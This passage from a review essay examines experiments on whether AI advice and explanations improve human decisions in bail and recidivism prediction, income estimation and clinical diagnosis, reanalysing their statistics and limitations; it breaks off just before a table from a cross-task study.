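In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi tested advice without explanations. They described the task to 103 participants as helping with bail decisions and told them that the AI was right 68% of the time. Most participants said they had served on a jury. For each of 50 defendants from the COMPAS data, participants predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again.

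Participants changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Applying the earlier accuracy formula to the published figures, we estimate that agreement with right advice rose from about 73% to 79%, and agreement with wrong advice from about 68% to 75%. Participants became slightly more accurate because they agreed with the AI more often and it was right more often than not, but they got no better at spotting its errors. The AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements, but participants switched to its answer in only 23% of them.

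In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, participants who disagreed with the AI were if anything more willing to accept its advice when it predicted that the defendant would reoffend. Participants had predicted reoffending in 1,149 cases where the AI did not, and the advice reduced that number by 18%. The opposite disagreement occurred in 309 cases, and the advice reduced that number by 26%. The researchers conclude instead that advice had more effect when it predicted no reoffending. Twice as many answers did change to "will not reoffend" as to "will reoffend" (260 against 130), but participants had more answers to change in the first direction because they had started out predicting far more reoffending than the AI did.

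In two further experiments, with 20 people in each group, the researchers tried to make people use the advice more. Feedback after every case had no detectable effect, and neither did paying £0.20 for each right answer and deducting £0.20 for each wrong one. When false positives cost £0.50, people predicted reoffending about 7 percentage points less often before they saw any advice, and when false negatives cost £0.50, they predicted it about 11 points more often. Neither penalty changed how often they revised their answers after seeing the advice; only paying them to agree with the AI did. With groups this small, the experiments could have missed a change of four or five points, which would be large given that people revised only 8% of their answers.

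### The same score for black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked whether people respond differently to a risk score depending on the defendant's race. They recruited 554 online workers and showed each one profiles of 25 real felony defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested before trial. The profiles included race, which the model behind the score did not use. About half of the participants saw the score, and none saw an explanation of it.

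A participant's payment for each case depended on this formula, in which the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Under the rule, people earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate. The average reward was 0.756 without the score, 0.786 with it, and 0.807 for the model's own predictions. The score produced a similar share of the possible improvement in people's predictions for black and white defendants.

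To see how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant:

influence = (prediction with score − prediction without score) / (score − prediction without score)

An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's own estimate, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

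Green and Chen describe this as a 26% stronger influence, but the difference in predicted risk was small. Higher scores raised the estimates by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. That gap was not statistically significant when they averaged the predictions for each defendant, though a similar gap was significant when they counted every prediction separately.

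Participants also adjusted the score differently for black and white defendants. They raised it for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29% and 37%, respectively. Race did not predict these adjustments once the researchers accounted for the rest of the profile. Participants raised the score for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, which the score already included, and black defendants had more of these on average. An explanation could plausibly help by showing people that the score already includes a defendant's long record.

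### Feature lists and altered defendants

Ibrahim and colleagues used Green and Chen's measures to test the effect of explanations. They recruited 559 online workers, who each rated 30 defendants from the COMPAS data on a scale from 0 to 10. One group saw no advice and another saw only a risk score. Two other groups saw the score with a feature-based explanation, made with SHAP, that listed what had raised or lowered it. One got the full list and the other got only the strongest feature in each direction.

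The last two groups saw counterfactual explanations from a program called DiCE. It produced three altered versions of the defendant that would have received the opposite prediction, for example with a different number of prior convictions. For one group it could change any of the model's six inputs, and for the other only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

The researchers measured accuracy with the same squared-error formula. They then calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each kind of help closed:

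| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and full feature list | 54% |
| Score and strongest features | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 38% |

Every group with advice did better than the group without it, but no explanation helped significantly more than the score alone. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) also found no benefit from explanations, both in a similar task and in one about loans.

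Each form of explanation helped in some way. When people saw the full feature list, their fairness ratings matched how evenly the model's false positives fell on black and white defendants in their own cases. When people saw the varied counterfactuals, their accuracy ratings matched how well the model had done, and they also predicted better than the score-only group in cases where the model was badly wrong.

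The evidence for these successes is weak. The researchers tested whether people in each of five groups could judge their own performance, the model's accuracy and its fairness, and adjust their reliance to its fairness. Two of these 20 tests succeeded at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. All five groups, including the one without explanations, relied on the model more when it was more accurate.

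The counterfactual group may have predicted better when the model was wrong simply because the altered profiles made people follow the model less. That would also make their predictions worse when the model was right. They presumably did do slightly worse in those cases, since the group was no more accurate overall.

Neither form of explanation improved accuracy, fairness and reliability together, partly because one shows what drove the score, while the other, the counterfactual, shows what would have reversed it. One participant objected that the counterfactuals gave no reason for the actual score. Others found the altered defendants too unlike the real one to be useful.

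However, neither form of explanation shows whether the defendant is one of the many the model gets wrong. Both could also leave unfairness hidden, because the model did not use race and so race could not appear in the reasons, even where prior convictions or age produced unequal errors. No explanation significantly narrowed the gap between participants' own false positive rates for black and white defendants.

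Participants adjusted for race in the opposite direction from those in *Disparate Interactions*. Relative to the model, they lowered the scores of black defendants more than those of white defendants, even when they saw no explanation. The difference was largest with the varied counterfactuals (0.59, against 0.15 with the score alone). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had heard about biased algorithms and were correcting for the bias. One participant wrote that they "tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects" for this reason. Nobody in Green and Chen's study had mentioned such a strategy. The two studies used different models and defendants, so changing attitudes may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the direction of the effect did not carry over from one study to the other, although both recruited US workers from the same website for very similar tasks.

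### Trust over a series of legal cases

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, studied how trust in an AI develops with repeated use. They used a related task, in which people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with AI advice, and varied whether the AI was accurate and whether its explanations were human-like. Trust was higher with the accurate AI, and people's stated trust in it grew as they worked through the cases. Human-like explanations raised trust only when the AI was accurate.

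This is closer to trust calibration than anything in the reoffending experiments, possibly because of the task. People can learn from experience which systems to trust only if they can recognise at least some of the errors. A recommendation of 20 years for shoplifting is obviously absurd, but a 60% risk of reoffending never looks that way, and it remains a reasonable estimate even if the person does not reoffend.

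### Explanations and judgements of fairness

Explanations may also help people decide whether anyone should use the system. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to rate how fairly a model had made six predictions about reoffending. They trained one version of the model on the raw COMPAS data and another on the same data after a procedure that removed most of the racial bias. The procedure reduced the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 means no effect, and accuracy stayed at about 67%.

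Each participant saw one version of the model and one of four kinds of explanation: feature weights, statistics about the training data, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. The sample included predictions that would have flipped if the defendant's race had been different.

Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the corrected one, and rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Explanations of the individual case revealed this dependence on race better than general descriptions of the model did. The counterfactual showed it most clearly, by stating that a person of another race would have received a different prediction. This lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought it wrong to use race, and not among the third or so who considered it fair or were neutral.

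The model's average confidence was only 52% for the predictions that depended on race. Some participants may have objected to this low confidence as well as to the use of race, particularly if they saw that similar past cases had split almost evenly. Participants did not have to use the advice, so the study cannot show whether people who call a model unfair then stop following it.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people granted or denied parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. Each participant decided alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and a chart of the model's supposed racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts, and the advice was right half the time. Participants' accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

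The paper reports that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gap between each person's accuracy for black and white candidates shrank. But people made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and chance alone tends to produce larger gaps when each person makes fewer decisions. The last column below shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

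| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance alone could explain the whole decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that having different numbers of decisions in each condition would not matter, but the pattern in their results suggests that it did. The charts may still have helped, but a convincing test would need equal numbers.

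### Moral weight or difficulty?

The moral stakes of predicting reoffending probably have little to do with why explanations failed to raise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found no gain from explanations when people guessed strangers' incomes, where nobody's freedom was at stake. In both tasks, participants see roughly the same facts as the model, and those facts are not enough to determine the answer. Explanations are likely to have the same result in other tasks of this kind, such as predicting which customers will cancel a subscription. The effect of feedback on unaided accuracy seems to depend on how many defendants reoffend, since it was small when about half did and very large when few did.

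Dodge and colleagues' two models were equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain why people rated one as less fair. Participants' views on the use of race also affected how they reacted to the same explanation. These results should also apply to hiring or lending, where people hold similar views about race and sex, but there is no reason to expect them in a task such as predicting machine failures.

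The racial differences in how people adjusted the scores are harder to explain. Counting a criminal record twice is a statistical mistake that people could make with any prominent feature in any task. People who lower a score because the police may have made unfair arrests are making a moral and political judgement, which depends on what they have heard about algorithms. When predictions are checked against arrest records, both count as errors if they move the prediction away from the recorded outcome.

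Moral considerations may also matter more in real courts than in these experiments. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that study participants usually make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending still has to decide whether that justifies jail. Green and Chen (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that more accurate predictions need not lead to better decisions, because officials must balance risk against other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's abstract of a talk on their work, reports that risk scores made people more averse to risk in experiments on pretrial release and lending. An explanation that lists only factors that raise risk could strengthen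 that tendency, and a study that scores only predictions would not detect this.

To separate the effects of moral weight and difficulty properly, an experiment would have to keep the profiles and the model fixed and change only what the prediction is used to decide, such as detention in one group and an offer of job training in another. None of these studies did this. Wang and Yin, Liu and colleagues, and Alufaisan and colleagues compared reoffending with other tasks, which changes both moral weight and difficulty at once.

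## Experiments with clinicians

In the reoffending and income experiments, participants usually had the same facts as the model and no special knowledge, so they had little chance of noticing its mistakes. Clinicians have years of training and often know more about the patient than the model. If explanations help knowledgeable people reject badly reasoned advice, experiments with clinicians should show that benefit.

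### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place

One of the largest tests is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states an online survey describing nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Participants read each patient's symptoms and test results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that each of three conditions had caused the respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways). Accuracy was the share of correct answers across all three conditions.

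Participants judged the first two patients alone, which set a baseline. For the next six, they saw an AI model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. For the last patient, they saw advice from an imaginary colleague instead. A random half of the participants also saw a heatmap with each AI estimate. At least one case was completed by 457 people, 231 without heatmaps and 226 with them.

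The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so clinicians had reason to distrust a diagnosis based on bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was not working properly.

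They mostly did not. Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%), and it changed as follows:

| What participants saw | Change from baseline (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

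With the biased models, heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps could therefore have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even at the top of the range, clinicians with a biased model and a heatmap would have been about four points less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

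The gain of 4.4 points over no AI is the combined effect of the standard model and its heatmap explanation. The model alone accounts for 2.9 points, so the heatmap added about 1.5, and the intervals for the 4.4 and 2.9 figures overlap for about two thirds of their width. The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have shifted all four figures. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without heatmaps, because the researchers randomised who saw them.

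Most of the accuracy that clinicians lost with biased models was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom they correctly judge not to have it. They more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, as we would expect if they followed a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit of AI. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the biased one for a share b of patients and like the standard one for the rest. With heatmaps, the gains and losses balance when 4.4 × (1 − b) = 9.1 × b, so b is about 33%. Without heatmaps, b is about 20%. The differences behind the gap between these two estimates are too small for the study to establish. On either estimate, though, a model could badly mislead doctors about one patient in ten and still raise their average accuracy, so a hospital that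 monitored only the average would miss the problem.

The heatmaps may have failed partly because they show where a model found its evidence but not what it concluded from it. A bright patch over the collarbones could mean that the model is estimating age, that it has found a faint sign of disease, or that the heatmap is a poor approximation of the model. Jabbour and colleagues also note that their participants were the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the explanations better. Radiologists are the obvious candidates because they read scans for a living.

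Another possibility is that clinicians do not treat explanations as something to check. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) reports an experiment in a simulated intensive care unit. Doctors examined a mannequin representing six patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and prescribed the next hour's fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. The doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies.

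### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images in the same order, this time with an explanation of the AI's diagnosis. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

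The explanation named visual characteristics that dermatologists use to recognise melanomas and moles, and outlined where each appeared in the image. The AI could do this because dermatologists had annotated many of its training images with their own reasons. A plain heatmap, by contrast, leaves the doctor to work out what the highlighted region contains.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist diagnosed correctly. It rose 2.8 points, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). This means each dermatologist correctly diagnosed slightly less than half an image more on average. The 51 remote participants gained 3.2 points, and the 25 who attended in person gained 2.3, which was not statistically significant in so small a group.

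Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. People who judge 16 images twice will rarely give exactly the same answers, so some of the 20 would probably have got worse, and some of the 34 better, without any explanation. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the images twice with the AI's diagnosis alone. Without that group, we can't tell whether explanations helped some doctors and harmed others. If explanations made no difference to anyone, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time.

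The study's main results combine the images that the AI got right with those it got wrong, but the published figures for the in-person group allow a rough estimate for each kind. These 25 people made 400 judgements in each round. They disagreed with the AI 58 times without explanations and 45 times with them, so they agreed 13 more times. They also gave about nine more correct answers. If the AI gave the same diagnoses in both rounds, about 11 of the extra agreements were with right advice and two with wrong advice.

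This AI was 86.5% accurate on its test images, so the same split would appear if people simply agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The in-person group's gain therefore looks like the gain from shaded words in the hotel review study, where people became no better at spotting errors. The remote group may have been different, because agreement barely changed, from 302 to 303, in the 353 remote judgements for which the paper reports it. If accuracy rose in those judgements as much as in the whole remote group, people must have chosen better when to follow the AI.

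### Why one study looks like a failure and the other a success

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because people compare different numbers. The table below compares AI advice with and without an explanation in both studies. The percentages for the hospital clinicians are the baseline plus the reported changes.

| Participants and model | AI alone | AI and explanation | Difference (points) |
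|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% | +2.3 (from unrounded figures) |
| Dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | +2.8 |

Explanations added roughly two points in every row. The first study is discouraging because the biased models caused an 11-point loss, and Chanda and colleagues did not test a similarly biased AI. Theirs made ordinary mistakes on a minority of images. Nobody knows how dermatologists would have responded if the AI had systematically called moles melanomas in older patients and pointed to wrinkles as the reason.

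The dermatology study's design could also make explanations look more helpful than they were. Jabbour and colleagues compared two randomised groups, while every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second round. A small benefit from practice, or from having seen the images before, would therefore look like a benefit from explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but concede that the evidence comes from radiology. They also mention that participants may have been more careful in one round than in the other. The whole effect was less than half an image in 16, so a small influence from any of these factors could have produced it. Showing explanations first to a random half of the participants would have separated the effect of explanations from the effect of order.

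An earlier experiment by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), used similar explanations and found no significant gain in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the 2025 result may have been better because the newer AI was more accurate, participants had fewer other questions to answer, and they saw only the explanation the AI was most confident about. If so, small changes in presentation can matter as much as the type of explanation.

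Ud Din and colleagues find that results tend to favour explanations that name medical concepts or show comparable cases. In three small studies of prostate scans, with ten, ten and seven radiologists, participants rated heatmap-style explanations poorly and found lesions no more accurately with them. But they reported better understanding and scored scans more accurately with explanations based on medical concepts. In another study, 16 doctors who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%.

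The best-designed experiment in the review on what explanations clinicians need randomly assigned 118 people, who were not medical experts, to a counterfactual explanation (an altered scan) or one of two kinds of heatmap. Participants understood and trusted the counterfactuals more, but the experiment did not test whether clinicians would too.

In a larger study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result cannot be due to a faulty explanation algorithm. More detail can even reduce accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation, from confidence scores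 to maps of the tumour's location. According to the review, they were most accurate with the AI's answer alone, and the fuller explanations were harder to understand and did not change their trust.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Many clinicians say they want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed Danish psychologists, who liked seeing the factors for and against a prediction but would trust the system only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview. These are opinions about what would increase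 trust, so experiments are needed to test whether explanations do.

In an early experiment, reported in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched health professionals use a prototype system to diagnose invented cases of balance disorders. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis raised trust but also led to overreliance. With briefer explanations, participants doubted the system and relied too much on themselves. The study was exploratory, but the dilemma is real, because a designer who adds detail to reduce underreliance may cause overreliance. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, later compared four types of explanation in clinical decision support and also concluded that explanations can lead to overreliance.

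*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of trust and reliance. Nine sonographers (specialists in ultrasound scanning) and one trainee obstetrician estimated the ages of fetuses from 65 images of their heads, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart. The explanation matched parts of each image to parts of images from the model's training data, in effect showing the clinician that the fetus looked like others of a certain age.

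The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The ten individual changes listed in the paper give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by always adopting its estimate.

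Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance with the weight of advice, which applies the formula for Green and Chen's influence measure to each person's own first and final estimates. An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so they could not count how often people followed correct advice. A clinician who first guesses 200 days, sees a model estimate of 220 and settles on 215 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change. Green and Chen's lay participants averaged 0.61 for risk scores. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but these results don't suggest that professionals give a model's numbers much less weight than lay people do.

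Nicolson and colleagues also adapted the idea of appropriate reliance. They counted reliance as appropriate if participants moved toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first guess, and did not when it was further away. Participants did this for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate more than twice as often as they accepted a worse one.

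Participants' stated trust did not rise either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although neither change was significant with ten participants. They nevertheless became slightly more confident in their own estimates. By the end of the study they were less willing to use machine learning for this task in their own practice (3.5, down from 4.3).

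Participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69% and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Changes this large over 65 images are unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a difference of an image or two in the dermatology study could be. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

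People who found the explanations helpful were the ones whose errors shrank. Other evidence, however, suggests that clinicians cannot tell in this way whether an explanation is helping them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) tested intensive care doctors on drug and fluid doses. Nicolson and colleagues report that the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had influenced them.

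The 2024 dermatology experiment shows another way in which stated trust can mislead. Explanations raised dermatologists' stated trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.5%, but trust was almost the same whether the AI was confident (6.95) or unconfident (6.96). Trust did vary with whether the dermatologist agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. Trusting the AI because it confirms their own opinion does not protect a doctor from errors that both make.

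Clinicians can also accept advice even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Why counting positive studies is weak evidence

Reviews of this literature can give a much more favourable impression of explanations than the experiments above. Ud Din and colleagues report that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved clinical decisions in 23 of 34. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found more mixed effects on trust in their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Kelly and colleagues summarise that review as finding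 that explanations can raise trust when they are clear, concise and relevant to the clinical task, but can leave it unchanged or lower it when they are confusing or require too much effort.

A count such as 23 of 34 gives every study equal weight. The studies in the imaging review had between one and 118 participants, with a median of ten, and one of those counted as showing improved accuracy had four. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Researchers are also more likely to publish results that favour their new method, and a count of published studies cannot correct for that.

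More seriously, many of these votes are not about explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The review cites the full 6-point rise as a success, but 5.2 points came before anyone saw an explanation, and the last 0.8 was not significant. Of the changes that the neurosurgeons made because of the explanation, 31% were for the worse.

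If every study compared clinicians without AI to clinicians with AI and an explanation, and the AI was good, nearly all the results would be positive even if explanations did nothing. By that comparison, Jabbour and colleagues' standard model with heatmaps would count as a clear success. Measuring trust raises a similar problem. In twenty of the studies in the review, clinicians rated explanations without any comparison condition, so a high rating cannot show that explanations raised trust.

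Counting studies can also make explanations look worse than they are. The sonographer study would be counted as finding no effect, although its results are compatible with an improvement more than half as large as the one the model's estimates produced. A pooled analysis would avoid this by combining the sizes of the effects and giving precise studies more weight, but Ud Din and colleagues decided that the studies were too different to pool.

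Only eight of the 51 studies were rated as having a low risk of bias, and their results were less favourable. These eight include the study of neurosurgeons, the breast cancer study in which more explanation lowered accuracy, and a trial in a working emergency department. In the trial, 45 doctors treating patients were shown an AI's reading of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, along with heatmaps. The AI was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

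Few studies tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, which is the question that matters most for safety. Ud Din and colleagues found six that tested this directly. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one had none. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians went along with 86% of the AI's predictions even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. In both positive studies, the researchers had changed how the advice worked, for instance by presenting the case for and against a diagnosis, instead of adding an explanation to a single answer. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that many positive results for trust are weak evidence that explanations protect against errors.

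### What professional training changes

Training seems to make people somewhat harder to mislead. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of studies across medicine, found that wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. The nurse study describes an experiment with 223 dermatologists who relied little on the AI overall, but more on right advice than on wrong advice. This is closer to appropriate reliance than most results from lay participants, although people who rarely follow the AI lose much of its benefit.

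Explanations may also help less when people already know the task. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations helped people without expertise in the task, while the improvement among experts was not significant. However, years of experience are a poor guide to who benefits. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' experience and how much explanations helped them, but their 2024 study found that explanations helped more when people said they used dermoscopy (examining skin with a special magnifier) more regularly.

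Some errors persist after training because clinicians and AI systems make the same ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors saw wrong suggestions in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 (57%). In other consultations, the researchers ran the AI in the background without showing its output, and the doctors' diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Many of the matching errors would probably have occurred without the AI, so the 57% rate alone would overstate overreliance. As with the income task, people and the AI partly failed on the same cases, though for a different reason. Doctors and models may both mistake a rare disease for a common one with the same symptoms.

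Explanations are least likely to help when a clinician and the AI make the same mistake, because clinicians look harder when something seems wrong, and a mistake that matches their own opinion doesn't seem wrong to them. When the AI gave explanations, the eyes of the dermatologists in the eye-tracking study stopped at about 23 points on the screen if they disagreed with it, compared with 17 if they agreed. The pattern was the same without explanations.

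Doctors can also be swayed by wrong AI advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to have worked better for them. They did so regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general. Because the wrong advice affected both the treatment and how the doctors read the evidence, experience with these patients would not have corrected the mistake.

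Medical training also teaches people to read scans but not explanations of models. None of the participants in the sonographer study had used heatmaps to analyse images before. The task was new to them too, because they normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head and comparing it with a growth chart. One wrote that proof of the model's accuracy would be explanation enough. With practice, clinicians might learn which explanations signal a mistake, or they might stop looking at the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that had followed clinicians for long enough to tell.

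## The same experiment run on several tasks

Two studies of different tasks usually differ in many other ways too, as the hotel review and income experiments did. In their meta-analysis of such studies, Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing point out that some report better decisions with explanations and others only negligible effects, and that tasks and set-ups also vary. The timing of the advice alone may change the result. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and confidence score were less likely to agree with the recommendation.

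The most direct way to test whether findings transfer between tasks is to run one experiment on several tasks, with the same recruitment, procedure and form of explanation. If the results differ, the tasks are the likely reason. But tasks differ in several ways at once, including how many facts people have to read and how much they think they know.

Comparing an explanation's effect across tasks also requires a large sample, because the difference between two effects carries the random error of both. To measure that difference as precisely as the effect in a single task, a study needs four times as many participants. Even if explanations have a statistically significant effect in one task and not in another, the two effects may be the same size.

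### Advice helps most where the AI has a large lead

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) divided 300 online workers equally among six groups. Three groups predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, and three predicted income from the Adult census data. The researchers raised the income threshold from $50,000 to $88,000 to allow for inflation since 1994. On each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a rule-based explanation. Participants practised on ten cases and then judged 50. Any advice was visible from the start, and participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

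The rules came from a method called anchors, which looks for a few facts that keep the model's prediction the same even if the other facts change. For a census profile, the rule might be "married, with more than 12 years of education", meaning that the model predicts a high income for someone with those two attributes whatever their age or occupation.

The AI was right in about 84% of the census cases that participants saw and 69% of the COMPAS cases. On the census task, people who saw its predictions were significantly more accurate than people without AI. On COMPAS, people without AI were right 63.7% of the time, and the advice did not significantly change accuracy, with or without an explanation.

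The AI's accuracy could produce much of the difference between the income and reoffending results, even if people used its advice in the same way on both tasks. By the earlier formula, if people agreed with the AI 10 points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would rise by 6.8 points on the census task and 3.8 on COMPAS. With 50 people per group and scores that varied by about 9 points from person to person, the study could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. It could therefore have found the benefit on the census task and missed it on COMPAS.

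Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 1,296 online workers on each of three tasks. One task used the COMPAS records of defendants, and another used a US Justice Department dataset showing whether defendants released before trial missed court or were arrested again. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

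Researchers usually test an AI on a random sample of the data they collected to train it. Liu and colleagues thought that this made the AI look better and left people little to add. They trained their AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, or on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases of the same kind and ten of a kind the AI had never seen (younger defendants or shorter biographies). The table gives the accuracy of unaided people and of the AI on the same cases.

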